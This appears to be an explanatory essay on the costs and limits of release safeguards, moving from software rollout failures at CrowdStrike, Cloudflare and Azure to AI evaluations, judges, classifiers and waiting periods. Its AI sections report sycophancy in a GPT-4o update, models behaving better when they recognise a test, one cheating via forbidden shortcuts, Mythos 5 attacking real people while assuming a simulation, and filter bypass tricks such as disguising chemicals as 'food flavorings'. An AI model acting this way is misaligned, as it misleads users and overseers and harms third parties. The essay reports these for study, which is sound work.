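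It is hard to tell whether a bad measurement comes from a fault or from chance. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe the method they developed for this at Netflix. The company randomly sends some users to the new version and others to a fresh copy of the old one, so any systematic difference must come from the change. Netflix may miss a small fault if it tests for a difference too early, but a large fault harms more people the longer it waits.

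Developers are tempted to check the results repeatedly, but doing so causes more false alarms. A standard test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when used once will give one about 19% of the time when used at ten evenly spaced points as the data accumulate. Lindon and colleagues use sequential tests, which require stronger evidence at each check so that the overall false-alarm rate stays within its limit however often people look.

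They also compare more than averages. A new version might start most videos slightly faster and a few very slowly, leaving the average unchanged. Netflix considers those long waits a serious fault, so the test compares the whole range of waiting times. For a single look at n waiting times from one version, the margin of error on the share of waits longer than any given length is

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

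where α is the accepted chance of error. With α at 5%, 10,000 observations give a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. Halving the margin takes 40,000 observations, so a company that wants to detect smaller faults has to wait longer or expose more users.

### The exposure a staged release avoids

If a service has a million users and the company finds a fault while 1% of them have the change, the fault reaches 10,000 people instead of a million. But the company may not find it that early. Suppose a release goes to 1%, 10%, 50% and finally all users, with two hours between stages, and each stage has a 70% chance of revealing a fault that earlier stages missed.

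| Stage at which the company finds the fault | People exposed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 70% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 21% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 6.3% |
| All users, whether or not the company finds it | 1,000,000 | 2.7% |

The average exposure is 86,500 people, a reduction of more than 90%. Most of this exposure comes from the few faults that reach the last two stages, so better detection at the 1% stage would reduce it more than making that stage smaller.

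In return, every good change takes six hours to reach everyone. The delay hardly matters for a new button, because users don't know about it yet, but it matters more for a defence against an attack already under way. With these stages, the average user would wait about 4.8 hours for protection.

### Faults that escape

Rare faults can easily pass through the early stages. If a fault affects one user in 20,000, there is only a 39% chance that a group of 10,000 includes anyone affected. Even if it does, one more person seeing an error won't stand out if ten in the group normally do. After the full release, the fault affects about 50 people.

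A fault that takes time to appear can escape the checks in a staged release even if it affects everyone. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe such a case at Microsoft, whose Azure Front Door service directs internet traffic to customers' applications. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration (a set of values that controls how software behaves) passed every health check in a staged release. Servers crashed later, when a background task cleaned up old data. By then the system had saved the faulty configuration as its "last known good" copy, which it used for automatic reversal. The crashed servers took about 4.5 hours to recover fully.

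Microsoft had an outage earlier that month for a different reason. The protection system blocked a faulty configuration, but engineers bypassed the system during a manual clean-up.

Before the outages, a customer's configuration change took 5 to 10 minutes to spread worldwide. Microsoft responded by blocking all such changes for about a week, then adding stages and longer observation periods, which raised the time to about 45 minutes. By March 2026 it had fallen to about 20 minutes, according to Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Azure Front Door*. Changes therefore still took 10 to 15 minutes longer than before the outages, and Microsoft planned to reduce this delay further.

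Part of that improvement came from making faults appear sooner. Microsoft moved the delayed processing to the start and gave each server a separate Food Taster process that tries a new configuration before the processes serving customers do. In a January 2026 drill, engineers released a deliberately faulty configuration. Food Taster crashed, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and no customer traffic was affected. Food Taster uses some computing power on every server, but it let Microsoft shorten the wait.

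### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside customers' computers, where a failure can crash the whole machine. It released new versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage the release of Rapid Response Content, the frequently updated rules for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says this content is for responding to new threats at "operational speed".

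On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to new rules that used 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the data, the kind of C++ error that Rust is meant to prevent.

CrowdStrike ran several automated controls before release. Its tests accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read that field during testing. The validator that checked the update was also written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, which made the company more confident in its checks. More tests built on the same assumption would not have helped.

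A staged release probably would have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update, because affected machines crashed soon after receiving it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that couldn't repair machines that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running its software were back online.

The fast path existed for speed, which this update may not have needed. The update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike doesn't mention any attack that made it urgent. Delaying it for an hour of observation might have done customers very little harm.

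Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing this content in stages, with a waiting period before each wider group, and gave customers more control over when they receive it. It also added a check that the numbers of fields match, a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and tests that use a specific value in every field. These checks and tests are simple and probably take little time to run, but the waiting periods delay every update.

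### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare had a similar gap. It released software in stages but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. One file it sent this way helped a machine-learning model recognise bots (automated visitors to websites). The system rebuilt the file every five minutes. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) says fast and frequent updates were critical because attackers change their tactics quickly.

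On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare caused a file to contain duplicate entries. The program that read the file could handle 200 entries, and the file usually had about 60, but the new version exceeded the limit. The program stopped instead of handling the error. It was written in Rust, which had kept it from misusing memory, but visitors to many websites still saw an error page. The first errors appeared at 11:28, and Cloudflare restored most traffic at 14:30.

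Cloudflare was updating its database a few machines at a time, which made the fault harder to diagnose. During the update, the system sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and each file went to the whole network at once. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led staff to suspect an attack.

A month later, in the *Code Orange* plan, Cloudflare wrote that near-instant changes were useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". That seems true of this file, since most of the network could have kept using a slightly older version while the newest one ran on a small part for half an hour.

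In the meantime, a feature switch had caused a second outage at Cloudflare. On 5 December, the company was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off with the switch, which took effect everywhere within seconds. Cloudflare had used such switches to stop earlier incidents, but never on this type of rule (Cloudflare, 2025). The switch exposed an old programming error, which the Rust version of the same program didn't contain, and disrupted 28% of the company's web traffic for about 25 minutes. A feature switch can stop a fault quickly, but using one is also a change that can fail.

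By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases configuration in stages and rolls it back automatically. Its programs now keep using the last good file if they can't read a new one. If there is no good file, some let traffic through with reduced protection. AI reviewers also check all code against engineering rules, one of which forbids the shortcut that stopped the Rust program. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

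These controls took more than two quarters of intensive engineering, which the company prioritized over all other work. Teams could already release configuration in stages, but this took each team a lot of effort, so few did it consistently. The shared system reduces the effort needed for each new use, much as Google's early investment in Rust did for later projects.

### The price of leaving a control out

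CrowdStrike and Cloudflare saved a little time on every update that skipped staged release, then lost far more in one morning. Much of the loss fell on their customers, who had no say in how the companies released these files. A company that counts only its own engineers' time will therefore undervalue staged release.

That doesn't mean every company should have it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, argues that staged configuration is a lot of work and slows every deployment, so it makes little sense for smaller companies that need to change their products quickly. In terms of net cost, staging pays for itself if

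chance that an update causes an outage × loss that staging would avoid > cost of staging per update

Suppose staging costs half an hour's pay per update. If it would prevent an outage that costs a company 100,000 hours' pay, staging is worthwhile even if only one update in 200,000 would cause such an outage. If the outage would cost a small company only 100 hours' pay, staging is worthwhile only if more than one update in 200 would cause one.

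We can't estimate the probability in this formula from two outages. CrowdStrike had released six updates of the type that failed, and one was faulty, which gives a rate of one in six. Cloudflare's system builds its bot file about 105,000 times a year, so one failure in a year gives a rate of one in 105,000. Neither is a sensible estimate, because we chose these companies after their updates had failed. Companies that skip the stages and have no outage don't publish post-mortems about it. To estimate the rate, researchers would need records of all updates at many companies, staged and unstaged, including the faults that staged releases stopped early.

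## Why passing a test says less about an AI system

Automatic reversal works when a fault causes a measurable problem. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers and Cloudflare's produced error pages, so a machine could detect either fault quickly. An AI system usually doesn't crash when it gives a harmful answer. The reply arrives on time and in good English, and the user may even like it.

Fixed formal rules can detect syntactic failures, such as type errors or forbidden function calls. They cannot reliably detect semantic failures, which depend on meaning, context or intention. Compilers and conventional scanners mostly check for syntactic failures, so findings about them apply to AI systems only to the extent that those systems' failures are also syntactic.

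### Five hard cases

Suppose the online shop adds an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds by sending a command, known as a tool call, to the shop's software. The software can reject a command that contains a word where it needs an amount, and a rule can stop a £400 refund on a £40 order. But if a customer only asked how refunds work and the assistant issued one for the right amount, the command will pass both checks, and only someone who reads the conversation will see the mistake.

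A program that runs without errors can still implement the wrong policy. The shop's code might charge for Saturday deliveries that the managers meant to be free. If the developer misunderstood the policy, her tests contain the same mistake and pass. This failure is semantic until someone writes the right price into a test, after which a machine can detect it every time. As people write down more of what they want, machines can therefore detect more of the failures that used to be semantic.

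Checking is harder to automate for free text, such as confident but false medical advice. A rule could flag any dose of paracetamol above the adult maximum, but it couldn't detect when chest pain that a chatbot attributes to indigestion is really a heart attack. The confident tone doesn't help identify false advice, because correct advice can sound just as confident.

Flattery is even harder to test for, because the same words can be kind or dangerous depending on the situation. "You should trust your instincts" is harmless advice for someone planning a birthday party but bad advice for someone who wants to stop taking their medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, credited to Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

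Some answers are harmful only because of something said earlier. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a customer who asks an AI ordering assistant what is in the cart, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy, and tells it to confirm the order anyway. A polite confirmation would look fine to anyone who read only that reply. A rule that compares declared allergies with ingredients could catch the problem, but only if somebody anticipated it and the assistant reliably recorded the allergy.

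### A difference of proportion

Ordinary software can also do the wrong thing without crashing, as when the shop shows order 1001 to the wrong customer. Willison (2026) highlights a real example from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed the software around the model so that it would clear the model's older reasoning from any session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it then kept clearing the reasoning at every turn instead of doing so once. Nothing crashed, but Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to this and two other product changes, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the complaints lasted six weeks.

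AI systems fail syntactically too. They can send malformed commands or write code that doesn't compile, and ordinary automated controls catch these failures cheaply.

The proportions are probably very different, though. Unlike a delivery charge, a chatbot's reply usually has no single correct version, and reasonable people may disagree about whether it is acceptable. Users can also ask about anything, so a developer can't list all the situations to test.

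### What 3,000 clean tests can rule out

A test of the price to Leeds normally gives the same result every time until someone changes the code. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question well once and badly the next time. A passed test therefore shows only that one of the model's possible replies was good.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

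(1 − p)^3,000

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so at 95% confidence the tests rule out failure rates above about 0.1% but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this limit.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in 100 million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
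| 30 million | 0.00001% | 10 |

The true failure rate could be far lower than these limits, or even zero. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, they represent real use, and someone recognises every failure. If the developer tests 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions, the result covers much less than the number of tests suggests. If the checker notices only half of the failures, the limit for 3,000 tests doubles to 0.2%, or 200,000 failures.

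OpenAI has developed a way to make tests more representative. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write another (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). The technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, examines 13 cases in which the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

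The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, but one was wrong by a factor of 21. A model pretended to search the web while using the browser as a calculator in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, compared with a forecast of 1.7.

OpenAI still doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, which could mean up to 500 cases in 100 million. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Whether missing these failures matters depends on what they are, since 500 rude replies do much less harm than 500 replies that encourage suicide.

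### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, although the update had done well in automated checks. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used each week. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

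OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check before a release:

- Offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of questions, including some about its behaviour. These generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations can block a release. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users try the new model while others keep the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.
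- Experts also talk to the model at length. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. But the company had not told its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on good figures over a few people's impressions.

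The A/B test was a kind of staged release, and it failed because OpenAI judged the new model by signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of a model that agrees with them, so a bigger test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI had also added these ratings to the model's training as a reward. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The training and the A/B test therefore shared a weakness, just as CrowdStrike's tests and validator had.

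By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reversal limited the damage but couldn't undo decisions users had already made on the model's advice.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process, as a software team adds a test after a bug reaches users. These tests should help with the same failure next time. The company also promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some volunteers try certain models early.

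Giving more weight to testers' impressions is the more important change for catching unexpected failures, because testers can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. It also makes the gate less automatic, and testers will sometimes hold back a model that was fine.

### Faults in the machinery around Claude

A few months later, Anthropic's evaluations missed a different sort of problem. In its September 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company traces worse answers from Claude to three faults in the systems that run the model:

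- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%.
- On 25 August, a faulty configuration occasionally made the models produce unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code.
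- Another change, released around the same time, exposed a hidden compiler bug. The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

These were ordinary engineering faults, but many of their effects were on the meaning of answers. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, such as Thai characters in an English answer, but a test like that can't detect a slightly worse explanation of a legal contract.

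Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and staged releases to small groups. It says that the evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Noise can easily hide such a fault. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the model gets 80% of them right when it works properly and 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score drops by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Even if 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would drop by only 3.2 points, and the company would have to be testing the live service at the right time to see it.

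Users noticed the problem before Anthropic understood it, but their reports were confusing because each fault affected different people. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, while others saw nothing unusual. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

OpenAI's A/B test measured something that the fault improved. Anthropic's evaluations seem to have measured something that the fault made worse, but not precisely enough to detect the change. More sensitive tests can therefore help Anthropic, which has developed some. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. To fix the compiler fault, it switched to a more exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency, so this safeguard has a marginal cost.

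### When another model is the judge

People can't read millions of replies, so developers often use a second language model to grade them. A gate can then check for errors in meaning without a fixed rule for each one, but the second model can also grade replies incorrectly.

Zhang and colleagues studied an automated judge at their own company, whose AI assistant took orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They compared the automated checks with a thorough human review of the transcripts. In one batch, the checks caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, which had 100 conversations, they caught none of the 23 defects that reviewers confirmed. The checks did better on faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than on faults that depended on earlier messages.

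Much of this failure came from how the company had set up the system. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a possible bug in 125. But it could score only whether the assistant understood the customer's intention, sounded like the brand and personalised the reply, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about orders and confirmations under "brand voice". The gate didn't use these scores, and stopped a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a broken fixed rule. Connecting the gate to the judge would probably catch more defects, though it would also expose customers to the judge's false alarms.

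Other judges have the opposite problem and raise too many false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares a judge based on Claude Sonnet 3.5, by then an old model, with human labels on 855 pairs of answers. For answers that drew on an AI agent's memory, the judge flagged 112 safe answers as unsafe and missed only two unsafe ones.

Among answers written without that memory, the judge flagged 79 of the 83 that were unsafe, and 69% of its alarms were correct. About one in ten of those answers was unsafe. If only one in 1,000 were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

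Judges differ in which error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models' treatment of human rights, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. One of them, Fanar, had up to 20 misses for every false alarm. The fourth, ChatGPT, made more false alarms than misses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, on six safety criteria.

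Researchers can partly correct for these errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building a judge's error rates into the estimate of how often a model fails. The simplest correction is

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

A judge might detect 80% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of good answers. If it flags 5% of all answers, the true failure rate is (5 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or about 3.8%.

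The correction helps a developer decide whether a model is good enough to release, but not whether a gate should block a particular answer, because it doesn't identify which alarms are false. It also requires people to measure the judge's error rates first, and those rates can change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checks safety judges against 6,442 human-verified samples, identifies three kinds of change in the material being judged that make judges less reliable, including new methods of attack.

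### People who look for the failures

Attackers don't pick conversations at random, so a low average failure rate gives only limited protection against them. Suppose a forbidden request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, which is about the highest rate consistent with 3,000 tests and no failures. An attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attackers target ordinary software too, but developers can often fix a faulty database command so that it is safe whatever a user types, while a model that has learned to refuse one wording may still accept another. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system tested by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The safeguards had improved, though. The time AISI's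 testers needed to find a general way around the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

Judges' mistakes can also make attacks look more successful than they are. The Best-of-N attack submits many variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge calls any reply harmful. With enough variations, the judge is likely to mislabel at least one harmless reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that this attack relies disproportionately on such mistakes, so the model may be safer than its test results suggest.

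### Models that recognise a test

Even with a large sample and a perfect judge, test results will mislead if the model behaves differently during tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

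A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

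An AI system might behave better or worse in a test than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

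A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a more worrying result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment designed to tempt the model to cheat, where it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the author added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the share fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result may also be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line hints at the test's purpose.

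If a model cheats in 34% of real tasks and 7% of recognisable tests, running a million recognisable tests will only measure the 7% more precisely. Tests based on real conversations are more promising. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify which conversations were tests, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, but almost all of the traditional tests.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing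 so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

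## What AI safety gates cost and which lessons carry over

Tests before release can miss rare failures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so developers also use other gates. They filter conversations while people use the model, or change what it learns in training. Testing takes time, filters use computing power and block some harmless requests every day, and changes in training may remove abilities that honest users wanted.

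### Filtering conversations

Anthropic has published costs for filters that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models trained as filters. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Another model used the list to generate thousands of conversations for training the filters, so the company can cover a new danger by editing the list and training again.

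The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. With the filters, the model refused over 95% of attempts to trick it in automated tests, compared with 14% without them. At those rates, a company running the model on 1,000 servers would need about 237 more and would refuse an extra 38,000 of every 10 million requests.

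The study's best-known result comes from an earlier version of the filters. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000, and in more than 3,000 hours nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But that version refused far more legitimate requests, so the low refusal figure and the long human trial come from different versions of the filters. One apparent success was due to an ordinary engineering fault that let the system keep sending text for a moment after the filter had flagged a problem.

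People later found ways around the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a computer program, or told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A filter that checks only the answer can't decode those words, so the researchers built one that checks the answer together with the question. Testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new filter cost about 50% more to run than the old pair.

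The researchers then reduced the computing required in two ways. First, a small filter now reads everything and passes only suspicious conversations, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a more accurate filter. Frequent false alarms from the small filter are acceptable because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes similar work at Google, traces this arrangement to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. Second, the researchers used probes, which need almost no additional computing because they are simple calculations on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer.

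The finished system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the filter that reads question and answer together. In a trial where it ran in the background, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. We can roughly estimate its overhead from the earlier figures as 23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40, or 0.9% of the compute used to run the model. The true figure may differ because the systems guarded different models.

In 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, no one got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because nobody in the bounty programme managed it against the version without probes either, but specialists outside the programme later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

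### Ten million requests

Suppose people send a model 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for that 0.1% rate on a public collection of chats when they set some of their filters. The filter in this example would stop 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of its blocks would be correct.

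The developer could build a better filter or move the threshold, which is the score at which the existing filter blocks a request. The table uses invented but plausible figures for each option.

| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.1%) | 95 | 10,000 | 105 |
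| Better filter (95%, 0.01%) | 95 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Original with a stricter threshold (99%, 1%) | 99 | 100,000 | 1,010 |
| Original with a looser threshold (80%, 0.01%) | 80 | 1,000 | 13 |

The better filter wrongly blocks 9,000 fewer legitimate users and lets no more harmful requests through. The looser threshold also blocks 9,000 fewer, but it misses 15 more harmful requests. The stricter threshold stops four more harmful requests but adds 90,000 false blocks, or 22,500 for each. A developer who looked only at the stricter threshold's average of 1,010 false blocks per harmful request stopped would greatly underestimate how many were added to stop those last four.

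Whether the lost time is justified depends on the harm prevented. If a false block wastes two minutes of a user's time, the original filter wastes about 333 hours in total, or 3.5 hours for each harmful request it stops. That is easy to justify if the request would have helped someone make a weapon, but hard to justify if it would have produced a rude poem. The better filter reduces the time wasted per harmful request stopped to 21 minutes.

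Averages also don't show which users are wrongly refused most often. If 1% of requests concern chemistry and all the false blocks fall on them, a chemistry student has one question in ten refused. The student may use another company's model instead, and the two-minute figure doesn't account for that.

The benefit is just as hard to count. The 95 blocked requests might come from three people who kept trying, and one of the five that got through might be theirs. But someone without expertise who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers, so a filter that occasionally lets one through can still be useful against them. For the same reason, Sharma and colleagues concentrated on tricks that get past the filter for nearly every question.

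### Removing a skill during training

A change in training adds nothing to the cost of each request. It can also protect a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, though anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can leave out a filter.

The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed during training that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

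Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they would hardly stop a determined attacker. An attacker who needs to exploit only one of two flaws would succeed about 96% of the time with the released version and 99% with the uncut version, assuming the model's chances on each flaw are independent. Moonshot argues more modestly that an open model shouldn't extend what attackers can already do. By its count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%. The cuts put Kimi slightly behind that model instead of ahead of it.

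The 9.5-point drop is the intended effect of the change. The unwanted effect would be any loss of other skills, such as ordinary programming or finding flaws for people who want to fix them. Moonshot's published comparison of the two versions covers only exploitation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. So the released model is still very good at programming, though the version without the change might have been better.

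A small loss would be hard to detect. Suppose the uncut version solves 65% of general coding tasks and the released version 64%. A developer would need to give each version about 36,000 separate tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but a benchmark with a few hundred tasks could easily show no loss when there was one.

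Safety gates may also hinder defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help people check old code that rarely gets a security review, and exploiting a flaw is often the surest way to prove that it matters. A filter can in principle treat a security engineer differently from a stranger, but removing data from training affects both.

### Testing and waiting before release

Release tests take time as well as money, though some are fairly quick. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, describes the model as released on 16 July and due for open release by 27 July. That suggests the two institutes finished within 11 days of the launch, though their assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber capabilities.

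In proposing a minimum test period, annawang points out that some other faults of more capable models are hard to reveal in a short test, such as those that involve many copies working together, long tasks or memory. If a fault appears only after a month of continuous work, ten days of testing won't reveal it, just as a quick health check missed the delayed crash at Azure Front Door. The proposal also lets an auditor approve early use of a particular version in an emergency, for instance to counter a harmful model already causing damage. This exception is sensible but needs narrow limits, because CrowdStrike's fast path was also meant for urgent threats.

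In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait with a different purpose, meant to keep AI systems from speeding up their own development beyond human control. A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen (passage quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The rule restricts research and would not by itself stop the company from selling the model.

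A 60-day wait sets research back by less than 60 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 30% faster, they could have done those 60 days of work in 46, so they lose 14 days. If it would make them twice as fast, they lose 30. But the loss recurs with each new model, and delays to earlier models make later ones arrive late too.

Lifland estimated the total effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which published Lifland's post. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model for their estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

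| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's post) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Because they used the same model, their agreement doesn't confirm the figures. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large.

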